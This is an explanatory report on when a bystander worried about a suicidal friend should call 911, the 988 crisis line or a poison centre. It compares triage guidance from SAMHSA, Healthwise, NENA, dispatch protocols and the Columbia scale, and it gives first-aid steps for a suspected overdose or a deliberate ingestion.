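# Emergency call or crisis line: how bystanders, and the AI assistants they ask, should tell a medical emergency from suicidal thoughts

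## Whom can a bystander call, and what does each service do?

A man asks an AI assistant (a general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini) whether he should call someone, because a friend has just texted him that she can't do this any more. His message is too short to show what kind of help she needs. If she has already tried to end her life, she needs urgent medical help, even if she seems well. If she has had suicidal thoughts for months and wants company tonight, a long phone call might help her much more than an ambulance would. She may have a plan to kill herself, or she may have been talking about her job. He may be in the next room or in another country. He may not know most of this, and the assistant has only what he types.

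The man is a bystander, which here means anyone, in the room or at a distance, who can help the suicidal person. In the United States, this report's main example, a bystander can call the emergency number 911, the crisis line 988 or a poison centre, and in some places can ask for a mobile crisis team. These services respond to calls in quite different ways.

### Basic terms

Suicidal ideation means thinking about suicide without having acted. The Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration (SAMHSA) is the federal agency that oversees 988. Its *Advising People on Using 988 Versus 911* (2024) places these thoughts on a continuum from fleeting, vague considerations of death to persistent, highly specific thoughts, and neither end has to include a concrete plan. A suicide attempt is an act of self-harm with some intent to die, whether or not there is a visible injury. Means are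 whatever a person could use to harm themselves. Imminent risk is a judgement that the person is likely to act very soon unless someone intervenes, and two careful listeners can judge the same conversation differently.

Suicidal thoughts are far more common than suicidal acts. *Suicide Prevention* (2026), a report from GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, estimates that 14.3 million American adults had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024 and that 4.6 million of them made plans or attempted it. About two thirds did neither. Among adolescents aged 12 to 17, an estimated 2.6 million had serious thoughts of suicide, and 1.1 million of them, over 40%, made plans or attempted it. More than 49,000 people in the country died by suicide in 2023. The survey figures combine plans with attempts, and people who confide in a friend may differ from those who tell only a survey. Still, a person who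 tells a bystander about suicidal thoughts will often not have acted on them.

Triage means sorting cases by how urgently they need help and what kind they need. Advice that is less urgent than the case needs is called under-triage, and advice that is more urgent is called over-triage. Hepburn's *911–988 Interoperability Requires Improved Tracking and Federal Framework* describes a sample triage scheme for call centres from the National Emergency Number Association, a membership body for 911 professionals. The scheme has four levels: routine, moderate, urgent and emergent. Call takers can pass routine, moderate and urgent cases to 988, or send a mobile crisis team to moderate and urgent ones. They send police, fire or ambulance crews only to emergent cases, with or without a mobile crisis team.

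### 911 and emergency dispatch

A 911 call goes to one of several thousand local call centres, many of them under county control. *911 and Behavioral Health* (2026), a brief from the National Association of Counties (NACo), describes a sample process for handling a mental health call. The call taker first asks screening questions to distinguish a mental health crisis from a crime or a medical emergency. Further scripted questions cover distress, suicidal intent, substance use and disorientation. The call taker then chooses a response available in the area, which may be a transfer to 988, a mobile crisis team, police or an ambulance. Afterwards, the agencies are supposed to arrange follow-up care.

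911 centres can also locate a caller's phone far more precisely than 988 can. That helps when the caller is with the person in danger, but a bystander who is somewhere else has to give the address.

The response to a mental health call to 911 depends heavily on the county. The National Alliance on Mental Illness (NAMI, 2023) warned in its guide to 988 that 911 call takers often had no training in recognising a mental health crisis and could generally send only the police. Some counties have since added other options. In Boone County, Missouri, call takers can transfer certain listed types of call to 988. They stay on the line to introduce the caller to the counsellor and explain the situation before hanging up. Ramsey County, Minnesota, put social workers in the 911 centre. NACo reports that these social workers reached 8,249 callers at the first attempt, settled 78% of the calls by phone,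 referred 12% to mobile crisis services and sent 10% to the police. Call takers had already removed cases involving a crime or an immediate threat, so the police must handle more than 10% of the county's mental health calls overall.

Much of this redesign serves people who call about themselves. In June 2024, the International Academies of Emergency Dispatch, which write scripts for dispatchers, released a new script for suicidal callers called "Caller in Crisis (1st Party Only)", where "1st party" means that the caller is the person in crisis. *A Year of Hope With Protocol 41* (Murray, 2025), an article in the academies' own journal, reports that dispatchers gave about half of the first 526 recorded cases a low-urgency code, which typically means a transfer to a hotline. Those cases came from only 27 centres, though 97 agencies had adopted the script.

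A worried friend may get a different response. Henrico County, Virginia, sorts its calls into four levels of urgency, but it requires an in-person response when the report comes from a third party. A bystander who calls 911 there should expect a welfare check, which is a visit to see whether the person is safe. The visitor may be a mobile team, an officer from a specialised behavioural health unit or a patrol officer with crisis training. Other counties may have other rules.

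### The 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline

988 has been the national number for suicidal and other mental health crises since July 2022. More than 200 independent centres answer it at all hours, free, by phone, text or online chat. A caller hears a short menu, with options for veterans and Spanish speakers, and then reaches a trained counsellor. The counsellor listens, asks how the problem is affecting the caller or their loved one, and works out a plan covering the people who can help, the next steps and local services. The counsellor helps mainly through the conversation itself, whereas a 911 call taker collects information in order to send someone.

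People can contact 988 about somebody else, and NAMI explains that the counsellor will then work with them on how to support that person. It is hard to find out how many contacts are of this kind. GAO's August briefing, *National Crisis and Support Hotlines* (2026), doesn't give the share for 988. As one indication, it reports that about 73% of contacts with the National Maternal Mental Health Hotline, a much smaller federal service for pregnant women and new mothers, came from people calling for themselves in fiscal year 2025.

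Since September 2024, 988 has used the phone's approximate location to send calls to a nearby centre, where the counsellor is likely to know the local clinics and crisis teams. It does not receive the caller's exact location. The centre is near the bystander, who may be a long way from the friend. Texts are still routed by the phone number's area code, and chats by the zip code the user enters. If no local counsellor answers within about two minutes, or about five for texts and chats, the contact moves to a national backup centre, whose staff know less about services in the caller's area.

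The channel makes a real difference to the wait, as GAO's figures for the fiscal year from October 2024 to September 2025 show.

| 988 in fiscal year 2025 (GAO) | Calls | Texts | Chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all contacts | 68% | 17% | 15% |
| Monthly answer rate | 89–90% | 95–99% | 77–95% |
| Average time to answer | about 30 seconds | about 1 to 9 minutes | about 1 to 5 minutes |
| Answered by a local centre, September 2025 | 83% | 43% | 39% |

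Contacts count as unanswered when the person disconnects before a counsellor picks up, which happens in about one in ten calls. Phoning is the best option for a bystander in a hurry, because calls have the shortest average wait and are more likely to reach a local counsellor.

Counsellors can call emergency services themselves, though SAMHSA has said that fewer than 2% of calls need this. SAMHSA's *988 & 911* (2025), a toolkit for local agencies, notes that 911 and police may become involved when harm is imminent or someone needs medical care.

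### Poison centres and mobile crisis teams

A poison centre advises on whether something a person has swallowed, breathed in or otherwise absorbed is dangerous, and what to do about it. American centres share one free number, 1-800-222-1222, which works day and night. Nurses, pharmacists and doctors with training in toxicology take the calls. They ask what the substance was, when the exposure happened, and the person's age and current condition, then advise whether to watch the person at home or go to hospital. Anyone can call on another person's behalf, and hospital staff use the same service. If someone may have taken a substance to die, the centre will normally direct them to hospital even if they feel fine. Someone who has collapsed, is having a seizure, is struggling to breathe or will not wake needs 911 first. A poison centre does not replace a crisis line, because its staff specialise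 in toxic substances.

Mobile crisis teams are mental health workers who travel to a person in crisis, usually in place of police. A bystander often cannot call a team directly and has to ask 988, 911 or a county crisis line, whose staff decide whether to send one. According to NAMI's 2023 guide, communities with well-developed crisis services estimate that they send a team to fewer than 10 to 20% of crisis line callers, and most of those visits end without further intervention.

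Pew Charitable Trusts' *911 call centers lack resources to handle behavioral health crises* (2021) found that fewer than half of the 911 centres responding to its survey had mobile crisis teams available in their area, even counting teams that included a police officer. The survey predates 988 and the county programmes above, so coverage may well have grown since. A bystander can ask the 988 counsellor what is available locally.

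### How many people use each service

Use of 988 keeps growing. In *988 Enters Its Fourth Year as Demand Grows* (2026), the health policy research organisation KFF counts over 23 million calls, texts and chats since the launch in July 2022. As of March 2026, the volume was 15% higher than a year earlier and nearly 50% higher than two years earlier. Pew Charitable Trusts' *4 Years Later, 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Shows Successes and Opportunities* (2026) reports a rise of 11.5% from the first quarter of 2025 to the first quarter of 2026. GAO counts about 7.4 million contacts in fiscal year 2025, or a little over 600,000 a month, up 23% from the year before. These totals include people in any kind of emotional distress, and many contacts are not about suicide.

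The dispatch academies claim that 911 still takes more mental health crisis calls than 988. *Most mental health crisis calls still answered by 911, not 988*, an article on the police trade site Police1, gives their figure of at least 24 million such calls to emergency centres in 2023, compared with 17 million contacts to 988 since 2022. The 988 figure covers about three years, so the annual gap would be wider. 24 million is more than three times what 988 received in fiscal year 2025.

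But nobody counted those 24 million calls. The United States has no national database of 911 calls, and the figure is 10% of a round estimate of 240 million calls a year. Murray takes it from a local television station's news story. A slide on the National Academies website presents the same 10% as a conservative estimate. Hepburn, in *The Reporting System 988 Estimates Haven't Included*, traces the percentage partly to a report on police spending. That report found that law enforcement agencies spent an average of 10% of their 2017 budgets on responding to and transporting people with mental illness, but the share of a budget spent on this work is a poor guide to its share of calls.

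Other estimates vary widely. The Vera Institute, a criminal justice research group, put the behavioural health share of 911 calls at around 20% in 2022, with more than 35% in Baltimore. Hepburn looked at calls that the cities themselves had tagged as behavioural health and found 3.8% in Austin in 2024 and 1.25% in Seattle in 2023. These low figures probably miss calls that dispatchers filed under another heading, since each city uses its own tags. Out of 240 million 911 calls a year, the Vera Institute's national estimate would give 48 million behavioural health calls, Austin's share about 9 million and Seattle's 3 million. Even Austin's share would put 911 somewhat ahead of 988, but Seattle's would put it well behind. It is safe to say that 911 handles millions of these calls, and plausible but unproven that it handles most of them.

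### What the public knows about 988

In June 2026, Ipsos surveyed 2,046 American adults for NAMI (2026), with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. While 74% had at least heard of 988, only 29% were at least somewhat familiar with it. Almost one in ten said they had contacted it for themselves or someone they knew. Three quarters of that group said they got some or all of the help they needed, but the group is small and NAMI campaigns for the service.

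Worries reported in the same poll may explain some reluctance to call. Among adults, 54% were concerned that they might have to pay (contacting 988 is free), 52% that police would come, 49% that the call would not stay private, 48% that someone might force them into hospital and 42% that they might end up in jail. A bystander can have the same fears for a friend. SAMHSA wrote its 2024 guide for healthcare providers partly because research had found that they, too, were confused about when to use 988 and when to use 911.

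## Which facts separate an emergency from suicidal thoughts?

The friend who texted that she can't do this any more may be injured, about to act, or thinking about suicide with no intention of acting tonight. Three questions, asked in order, separate these cases. Has she already hurt herself or taken something? Is she in the middle of an attempt? If neither, does she have a plan, the means and an intention to act now?

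If someone has hurt themselves, taken something or started an attempt, the bystander should call 911, even if the person regrets it or says they feel fine. The bystander should ask about these first because the person may need medical treatment whatever else they say. If nothing has happened yet, most of the American guidance below treats the case as an emergency only when the person has a plan, the means to carry it out and the intention to do so.

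Almost every home contains something a person could use to harm themselves, so the useful question about means is whether she has what her own plan requires. Intent is different from a wish to die, since a person can want to be dead without intending to act on it. There is no agreed number of hours that counts as "now".

### SAMHSA's scenario table

SAMHSA's 2024 guide on 988 and 911 covers these cases, with separate advice for in-person and remote appointments. The phone numbers to call are the same for both.

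| What the person or a companion reports | Where SAMHSA directs them |
|---|---|
| Severe anxiety or a panic attack | Calming techniques, then 988 if the distress continues; 911 for severe physical symptoms such as chest pain |
| Suicidal thoughts without a clear plan | 988 |
| A specific plan, the means, and an intention to act straight after the appointment or call | 911 |
| A plan, but without the means or an intention to act in the immediate future | 988 |
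| Feeling overwhelmed by substance use, with no immediate danger | 988 |
| A suspected overdose | 911 |

The 988 row for people with a plan is ambiguous. It covers those "without the means to carry it out or an intent to act" soon, which could mean people who lack either one or only people who lack both. The first reading fits the rest of the table better, because the 911 row requires both, and someone who had the means but didn't intend to act soon would otherwise have no row.

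SAMHSA describes a person who shows signs of an overdose, or whose companion suspects one, but doesn't discuss someone who has taken something in order to die and still feels well. A poison centre would normally send that person to hospital, so a friend should treat them as already harmed. The table has no row for other injuries either, but elsewhere the guide lists injury and ongoing suicide attempts among the reasons to call 911.

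SAMHSA wrote this guidance for staff in primary care, mental health and ambulance services. These workers usually hear about the plan from the patient, can ask follow-up questions, and may have a colleague who can phone 911 while they stay in the room. A friend may have only a single text message, sent an hour ago. SAMHSA warns even professionals that some cases will be less clear, that the right choice can change as new information comes in, and that they will have to use clinical judgement, which most friends don't have.

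Even so, SAMHSA expects friends to apply the same distinctions. Its guide calls the family members, friends, classmates and coworkers who help someone make decisions in a crisis a "trusted network". Health workers are supposed to teach this network when to contact each number and rehearse the switch from 988 to 911 with them. The same facts make a case an emergency for a friend as for a nurse, so friends can use the table well when the facts are clear. They struggle to apply it when the facts are unclear, because they have less practice in asking about suicide and weighing vague answers. A 988 counsellor can help with both over the phone.

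### One example in four versions

Suppose the man reaches his friend by phone and then asks an AI assistant for advice. In every version of his message, he says that she lives alone, has not hurt herself or taken anything, and keeps thinking about killing herself. Each version changes one fact from the previous one.

1. She has no plan and nothing at home that she would use, and she says she won't do anything tonight.
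2. She has a plan, but nothing at home that she would use, and she says she won't do anything tonight.
3. She has a plan and has what she needs for it at home, but she says she won't do anything tonight.
4. She has a plan and has what she needs for it at home, and she says she will do it tonight.

Under SAMHSA's table, only message 4 leads to 911. The other three lead to 988, although a plan is a good reason to call at once instead of in the morning. If any of the four mentioned that she had just taken something, he should call 911 regardless of her answers about plans.

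Message 3 is the hardest of these cases. It differs from an emergency only in what she says about tonight, and she could change her mind after she hangs up.

### Where the authorities disagree

Some health organisations set a lower threshold for calling 911. Healthwise's *Suicide Threats* (2023), an article in University of Michigan Health's online health library, advises calling 911 if the person has a plan to harm themselves or someone else, with no condition about means or timing. A friend who followed this advice would call 911 for messages 2 and 3, whereas SAMHSA would have him call 988.

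The Healthwise rule is easy for a frightened reader to remember and follow, whereas a friend who has to establish three facts may get one wrong. Research on suicide deaths also gives some support to treating a plan as a serious sign. *Association between suicidal ideation and suicide* (McHugh, Corderoy and colleagues, 2019) pooled 71 studies and found that suicide plans were associated with about 8.5 times the odds of later dying by suicide, and suicidal thoughts of an unspecified kind with about 3.2 times the odds. However, only four of the studies measured plans, and those four included threats of suicide.

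The main objection to calling 911 for any suicide plan is that plans are common and many people who have one never act on it. In *Prevalence, Onset, and Course of Suicidal Behavior Among Adolescents and Young Adults*, a German survey, 65 participants reported having had a suicide plan at some point in their lives, and 26 of them reported an attempt. These numbers are small and rely on memory, and the survey could not include anyone who had died. They still suggest that calling 911 for any plan would send police or ambulance crews to many people who were not about to act. People in crisis and their relatives already tend to call 911 when nobody needs immediate medical help, according to the literature reviewed in *Understanding Factors Associated with 911 and 988 Use in Mental Health Crises*.

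Other emergency guidance is closer to SAMHSA's position. Draft dispatcher cards from Washington County, Virginia (2022) treat suicide as imminent when intent, plan and means are all present. SAMHSA's rule is better for a friend who knows whether the person has a plan, the means and a time in mind. If he knows only that she has a plan, he should ask her about means and timing, or phone 988 and ask the counsellor to help him find out.

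### How 911 dispatchers sort the calls

The National Emergency Number Association (NENA, 2025) worked with people from 911 and 988 services to write a standard for both kinds of centre. Its sample agreement between two centres sets two conditions for imminent risk. The person's present state must be closely connected in time to actions that could cause serious injury or death, and the person must indicate an intent to die, a plan and the capability to carry it out.

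Under the same standard, a 988 centre that asks 911 for help should explain why it judged the risk to be imminent, for example by passing on the specific plan, the timeline and anything the person has already done. It should also say if the information came from a friend rather than the person in crisis. If a bystander calls 988 about an attempt in progress or an imminent risk, the counsellor should transfer the bystander to 911 to give the details directly. The bystander should therefore still reach 911, but later than by calling it first. The safety policy of the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline (2023) makes sending emergency services to a person in crisis without their consent a last resort.

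NENA's standard also contains the four-level triage scheme, in which only the top level calls for the immediate dispatch of police, ambulance or fire crews. Small differences in wording separate the suicidal callers at each level:

- **Level 1 (routine)** covers suicidal thoughts with no plan, no means, or neither.
- **Level 2 (moderate)** covers suicidal thoughts with no plan or direct access to lethal weapons, in a person who needs to see a mental health worker face to face. Minor self-injury also belongs here.
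- **Level 3 (urgent)** covers suicidal thoughts with a plan and access to a weapon.
- **Level 4 (emergent)** covers an active attempt, a direct and immediate threat to life, or escalating suicidal comments from someone with a plan and a weapon within reach.

A person with a plan and a weapon can therefore be at level 3 or level 4, and the call taker has to decide whether the threat is immediate or growing. Weapons are the only means the scheme mentions at the upper levels, so it gives little guidance on plans that involve other means. The comparison below applies the three approaches to the four messages and assumes that the means in messages 3 and 4 are a weapon.

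| The friend's situation | SAMHSA | Healthwise | NENA's sample scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No plan | 988 | 988 | Level 1 or 2 |
| 2. Plan, no means | 988 | 911 | Level 1 or 2 |
| 3. Plan and means, not tonight | 988 | 911 | Level 3: 988 or a local team |
| 4. Plan and means, tonight | 911 | 911 | Level 4: immediate dispatch |

NENA offers the scheme as a sample that centres may use or change, and local rules differ. Hepburn reports that Los Angeles County diverts calls to a mental health service even when the person has a weapon, provided they are alone. In Houston, a weapon doesn't count as part of the crisis if nobody is wielding it or if the person can put it away. Under the State of Utah's protocol for its 911 centres, police go to every emergent mental health crisis and the centre immediately notifies a mobile team. An ambulance also goes if there is any sign that the person has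 harmed themselves or others. Less urgent callers go to the state's crisis line, and the call taker supervises the transfer.

*An EMD Milestone* (Fraizer, 2024), an article in the dispatch academies' journal, describes the three categories in Protocol 41, the academies' script for suicidal callers. Callers with "imminent suicide potential" express intent, have the means and could severely harm themselves at any moment. Those "intending suicide" have a plan and a method but have not begun to act. Callers with "suicidal ideation" have thoughts of suicide but no actual plan.

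The dispatcher first checks whether the caller is alert. A caller who isn't alert may be physically ill or injured, so the dispatcher switches to Protocol 25, a broader psychiatric script with questions that establish whether there has been an attempt. If the caller is alert, the dispatcher asks directly whether they are thinking of killing themselves. If they say yes, the dispatcher asks what they have done, what they plan to do and whether they intend to hurt anyone else. Bystanders should follow much the same order, checking physical condition before asking about intentions.

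Protocol 41 is only for people calling about themselves. Dispatchers handle a bystander's call with Protocol 25, which also covers depression and extreme emotional reactions, so the early Protocol 41 data don't cover how dispatchers sort reports from friends. In the first 526 Protocol 41 cases, Murray reports that nearly 60% of callers said they were thinking of killing themselves and 50% said they had a plan. About 29% of the calls involved weapons. If both percentages for callers refer to all callers, most of those thinking of suicide had a plan, so knowing only that a caller had one would do little to distinguish among them.

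Agencies are still adopting the script. Dispatchers must complete a four-hour course before using it, and Maine EMS (2024), which sets a single protocol for the whole state, approved it but first had to find money for the training. Clawson and Miko (2026) report in *Protocol 41* that 447 agencies had begun training their staff by August 2026. Clawson and Miko, who write for the academies, call the script effective and say no problems have been reported, but concede that it is too early to know whether it has a significant effect on callers.

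### The Columbia scale

The Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale is a set of questions that clinicians and researchers use to distinguish between kinds of suicidal thought and behaviour. The pocket card from the Columbia Lighthouse Project (2022) reduces it to six questions. The first five concern the past month:

1. Has the person wished to be dead, or to go to sleep and not wake up?
2. Have they had thoughts of killing themselves?
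3. Have they thought about how they might do it?
4. Have they had some intention of acting on these thoughts?
5. Have they begun to work out the details, and did they intend to carry out the plan?
6. Have they done, started or prepared anything to end their life, ever or in the past three months?

Someone who answers no to question 2 skips to question 6, so the card can detect recent preparations in a person who denies suicidal thoughts. The questions also separate intent from planning, since a person can have some intention of acting without having worked out any details. SAMHSA's table would send that person to 988, like anyone else without a clear plan, but the card marks the intention itself as high risk.

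The full scale divides behaviour further. *Developmental predictors of suicide attempts from childhood to early adulthood*, a 15-year study that used it, lists preparatory acts and aborted, interrupted and actual attempts. In an aborted attempt the person stops themselves, and in an interrupted one someone or something else stops them. Researchers need to know whether the person had any intent to die to decide if an injury counts as an attempt. This matters much less to a friend, who should get medical help either way.

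Friends and relatives can use the questions too. *The Columbia Protocol for Everyone*, from the Columbia Lighthouse Project, offers a community version with three to six plain questions. On the pocket card, any yes means the person should get mental health care, and a yes to question 4, 5 or 6 means they should get immediate help. A newer card for nursing homes, *The Columbia Protocol Suicide Risk Assessment Tool* (2025), from the Center of Excellence for Behavioral Health in Nursing Facilities, calls for further evaluation after a yes to question 2 or 3 and keeps the same threshold for immediate help.

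Both cards list 988, 911 and an emergency room as immediate help but give no rule for choosing among them. A friend can use the Columbia questions to learn that someone needs help today, but he still has to ask about means and timing to decide which number to call.

A friend should also avoid relying on the word "plan". In *Single-Item Measurement of Suicidal Behaviors*, researchers asked 263 people who had had suicidal thoughts, but no history of suicidal actions, whether they had ever made a plan to kill themselves. Two thirds said no. Of these, about 65% had thought of a method, and 29% of those who answered a further question about preparations had made some. A friend will learn more by asking the person whether they have thought about how they would do it and whether they have got anything ready.

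### How well do the questions predict what happens?

Researchers have mostly tested how well such questions predict deaths, which are easier to trace than attempts. In *Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale Screen Version*, Bjureberg, Dahlin and colleagues (2022) studied 18,684 consecutive patients at Stockholm's only psychiatric emergency department, where staff were supposed to ask everyone the questions. Thirteen patients died by suicide within a week and 107 within a year.

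The researchers looked for the score that best separated patients who died from those who didn't, and set the threshold at suicidal thoughts that included a method. This threshold flagged 56.5% of patients who died within a week (sensitivity) and correctly left 75.6% of survivors unflagged (specificity). For deaths within a year, sensitivity fell to 41.4%.

Even patients above the threshold were very unlikely to die soon. Of the 3,776 who scored that high, 7 died by suicide within a week, or about 1 in 540, and 37 died within a year. Treatment probably explains part of this, because the hospital admitted about half of them immediately, which may have prevented some deaths. About a fifth of the patients had incomplete answers, so the researchers estimated the missing ones.

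Researchers interpret these results differently. In an article from NewYork-Presbyterian, Dr. Posner, who developed the scale, says the Stockholm study showed that the screener "robustly" predicted suicide over a week, a month and a year. Bjureberg and colleagues more cautiously propose it as a first step before a full clinical assessment, and note that NICE, which writes clinical guidelines for England, advises against using risk scales to predict suicide. Patients with high scores died more often. After adjustment for age and sex, their odds of dying within a week were about 4.7 times as high. That helps a hospital decide whom to assess first, but a friend cannot use it to predict what one person will do.

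Suicidal thoughts predict death even less well outside psychiatric care, where most bystanders are. In the non-psychiatric studies that McHugh and colleagues pooled, only 22% of the people who later died by suicide had reported suicidal thoughts when asked. Among everyone who reported such thoughts, about 0.3% went on to die by suicide. The results varied greatly between studies, and the average follow-up across the studies behind such estimates was about nine years, so they are of little use for judging the risk on a single night.

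There is less evidence on attempts. *A Review of Suicide Risk Assessment Tools and Their Measured Psychometric Properties* reports that the Korean version of the Columbia scale has a sensitivity of 58.6% and a specificity of 79.6% for suicide attempts. If 50 people in a group of 1,000 were going to attempt suicide, the scale would flag 29 of them and miss 21. It would also flag about 194 people who would not make an attempt, so roughly one flagged person in eight would attempt suicide. The proportion would be lower in a group where attempts were rarer.

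The case for calling 911 remains strong when someone has taken an overdose or says she is about to act, because the danger is already present and the bystander doesn't have to predict it. The weak predictions matter more when she says she has no plan or won't do anything tonight. In the German survey, about a quarter of those who reported an attempt described it as unplanned. Intentions can also change quickly. *Exploring the ambivalence model of suicidality among Iranian patients* reports interviews with 15 people who had survived an attempt, 12 of whom described the decision as sudden. One recalled that an hour or less passed between deciding and setting out. Fifteen interviews cannot show how common this is, but they are reason enough for a friend who hears "not tonight" to ask again later the same evening, and to call 911 if the answer has changed.

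## When should a bystander call emergency services at once?

A bystander should call 911 before asking about suicide plans if the person may have overdosed, has deliberately swallowed something harmful, is attempting suicide or is holding a weapon. The right first aid and the safest place for the bystander to be depend on which of these is happening.

### What to tell any 911 call taker

The call taker usually begins by asking what the emergency is, but the bystander should first give the address, including the flat number and how to get in, in case the line drops. SAMHSA warns that some areas still lack the technology to locate a mobile phone precisely, so a caller in an unfamiliar place should look for a street name or a landmark. The bystander can then explain the problem in one plain sentence, such as "My friend took an overdose on purpose and I can't wake her." Saying "on purpose" matters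 because a call taker who hears only "overdose" may assume it was an accident.

The call taker will probably ask next whether she is awake and breathing, what happened and when, and whether there is a weapon. Answering does not delay the ambulance, though callers sometimes fear it will. SAMHSA explains that call takers pass the answers to the dispatcher while the caller is still talking. The bystander should stay on the line until the crew arrives, since the call taker may talk him through first aid or tell him to move somewhere safer. Putting the phone on speaker leaves both his hands free. If a second person is there, one can talk to 911 while the other helps.

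In many areas, bystanders can also text 911, which is useful when speaking aloud would be dangerous. Where texting isn't available, the sender normally gets an automatic reply with instructions to call. A voice call is better whenever it is safe, because questions and answers go faster and the call taker can hear what is happening.

### A suspected drug overdose

An overdose of opioids, such as heroin and many strong painkillers, slows a person's breathing until it stops, and eventually the heart stops too. Early on, opening the airway and giving rescue breaths may be enough to keep the heart going, according to *Part 10* (2025), the chapter of the American Heart Association's resuscitation guidelines on poisoning and other special circumstances. That stage can pass before an ambulance arrives, so a bystander can't wait to call until they're certain what the person took.

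San Bernardino County's instructions for naloxone nasal spray (2023) list the signs of an opioid overdose: no response to voice or touch, breathing that is very slow, irregular or absent, and pinpoint pupils. Naloxone temporarily reverses the effects of opioids. Anyone can give it, and people in the United States and Canada can buy it without a prescription.

Official instructions differ on whether to give naloxone or call 911 first. The manufacturer of Narcan, a naloxone spray, directs people to give the first spray before calling, and a fact sheet from the Alabama Department of Public Health lists the steps in the same order. The American Heart Association's *Opioid-Associated Emergency for Lay Responders Algorithm* (2020) puts the call first. SAMHSA's guide for health workers contains more than one answer.

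| Guidance | Order of naloxone and the 911 call |
|---|---|
| SAMHSA, chapter summary | Naloxone before the call |
| SAMHSA, in-person appointments | Naloxone comes first in the list, followed by a call "without delay" |
| SAMHSA, remote appointments | Call 911; the ambulance crew can give naloxone |
| Narcan and Alabama Department of Public Health | First spray, then call immediately |
| American Heart Association, 2020 steps | Call, then get naloxone |
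| American Heart Association, 2025 guideline | Neither giving naloxone nor waiting for it to work should delay the call or resuscitation |

The reasons for calling first are stronger. Naloxone spray can take several minutes to restore breathing and may need repeating. It typically does nothing against non-opioid sedatives, and it is extremely unlikely to help someone whose heart has stopped unless a rescuer is also giving CPR (chest compressions, with rescue breaths if possible). The American Heart Association acknowledges that starting CPR before naloxone departs from the medicine's prescribing information. It gives its strongest grade of recommendation to its rule against delaying the call, but that rule rests on expert opinion, as do 125 of the guideline's 235 recommendations. No study has compared naloxone with resuscitation alone.

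If a bystander already has the spray in his hand, the order makes a difference of seconds, and he can dial on speaker and give the spray while the phone rings. The order matters much more when the spray is in another room or he has to stop and read the leaflet. It also matters more when the overdose was a suicide attempt. Most fatal opioid overdoses are unintentional, and the instructions above are mainly meant for accidents. Someone who wanted to die may have taken a different drug, or several together, and naloxone may then have little effect.

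After checking for a response and calling emergency services, the bystander should see whether she is breathing normally. If she is but won't wake, he should turn her on her side, keep trying to rouse her, consider giving naloxone and watch her until the ambulance arrives. If she is not breathing normally, he should lay her on her back, start CPR and give naloxone as soon as someone can without interrupting CPR. Anyone else nearby can look for a defibrillator, a machine that gives spoken instructions and can restart some stopped hearts with a shock.

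The 2025 guideline calls for CPR with rescue breaths in these cases because the underlying problem is a lack of oxygen. The usual pattern is 30 compressions followed by 2 breaths (American Heart Association, 2025). Under the 2020 steps, rescuers not trained in rescue breaths were to give adults compressions alone. Compressions alone are still far better than doing nothing, and the 911 call taker can coach a beginner through them.

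A bystander who isn't sure that the drug was an opioid can still give naloxone. The same summary reports no known harm from giving it to someone in cardiac arrest, as long as it doesn't interfere with CPR. The Alabama fact sheet and the Narcan directions tell rescuers to wait two to three minutes after each spray and give another if the person has not woken. The bystander should tell the 911 call taker how many sprays they have given and when, what the person may have taken, and whether the person meant to harm themselves.

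The person still needs an ambulance even if she wakes up and insists that she doesn't, because the opioid can outlast the naloxone and slow her breathing again. In one study that the American Heart Association cites, this happened to 72% of patients who had received low, gradually adjusted amounts of naloxone through a vein. A spray works differently, so that percentage may not apply at home, but the association recommends that everyone who responds to naloxone be observed in a health care setting. How long they need to stay depends on the drug, and a bystander often can't be sure what it was. If she becomes very sleepy again before the crew arrives, the bystander should give another spray. He should stay in case that happens and because she may still want to die, and he should keep any remaining drugs away from her.

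For remote appointments, SAMHSA suggests encouraging someone who shows signs of an overdose but is still conscious to call 911 themselves. This advice fits a suicidal person badly, because someone who overdosed in order to die may not call, or may lose consciousness before finishing the call. A friend who hears about the overdose should call 911 themselves.

He should not leave her to "sleep it off", because someone whose breathing is failing can look asleep. A cold shower, coffee or walking her around the room wastes time and can cause a fall or choking. He also should not try to make her vomit, since a drowsy person can inhale the vomit.

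### A deliberate ingestion by someone who seems well

Suppose the friend phones to say that she took something an hour ago because she wanted to die. She now regrets it, feels fine and wants to go to bed. A bystander is most likely to wait in a case like this, and may miss the period when treatment works best.

Some poisons take hours to cause symptoms, but the delay doesn't mean they are less dangerous. Some tablets are designed to release their contents slowly. Some substances slow the gut, so the body keeps absorbing them long after the person swallowed them. Others do little harm themselves, but the liver turns them into a toxic product. The body can neutralise a certain amount of that product. Once its protective reserves run out, organ damage begins, though it may not cause clear symptoms until much later. Early nausea can even fade while an organ is failing, which makes the person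 seem to be recovering.

Treatment depends on timing. Doctors can sometimes stop a substance from being absorbed, but only while it is still in the gut. Some antidotes protect an organ very well if the patient receives them before the damage starts, but they do less with every hour of delay. Doctors can interpret certain blood tests only if they know roughly when the person took the substance. For one class of poison, the American Heart Association's 2025 guideline states that early and effective treatment may keep the patient's breathing and heart from stopping. The guideline has separate recommendations for more than a dozen kinds of poisoning, so the hospital needs to know what the person took as well as when.

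American poison centres manage most accidental exposures by phone, without sending anyone to hospital, but they handle deliberate ones differently. In the mid-2000s, the American Association of Poison Control Centers published a series of guidelines on handling poisonings by particular medicines outside hospital. As a general rule, it recommended sending anyone with stated or suspected self-harm to an emergency department immediately, whatever amount they reported taking.

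That rule is sensible because the reported amount is much less reliable after a suicide attempt. A parent whose toddler has opened a bottle will usually tell the poison centre everything they know. A suicidal person may be ashamed, want to avoid hospital or not remember, and she may have taken more than one thing. She could also take more after the call. Even if the substance did no physical harm, she needs a mental health assessment, which the poison centre can't give over the phone.

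Under this rule, some people will go to hospital and turn out to need no medical treatment. Neither they nor a bystander can know this in advance. A bystander should not try to judge from a label, a web search or an AI assistant whether the amount taken was dangerous, because that depends on facts the bystander may not have, such as the person's other medicines and the state of her liver.

The call to 911 should come first, and the poison centre can advise him while he waits. An ambulance is safer than his car, since she could collapse or change her mind on the way, and a driver can't treat her. She should certainly not drive herself. He should give the call taker this information:

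- the name of everything she may have taken, read from the packaging if possible
- the earliest time she could have taken it
- how much seems to be missing, even if he is only guessing
- her age, any illnesses, her regular medicines and any alcohol or other drugs
- how she is now, including drowsiness, confusion, vomiting or trouble breathing
- the fact that she took it deliberately

If he doesn't know some of these things, he should say so and not delay the call to find out. The packaging should go to hospital with her, including empty packets and anything from the bin.

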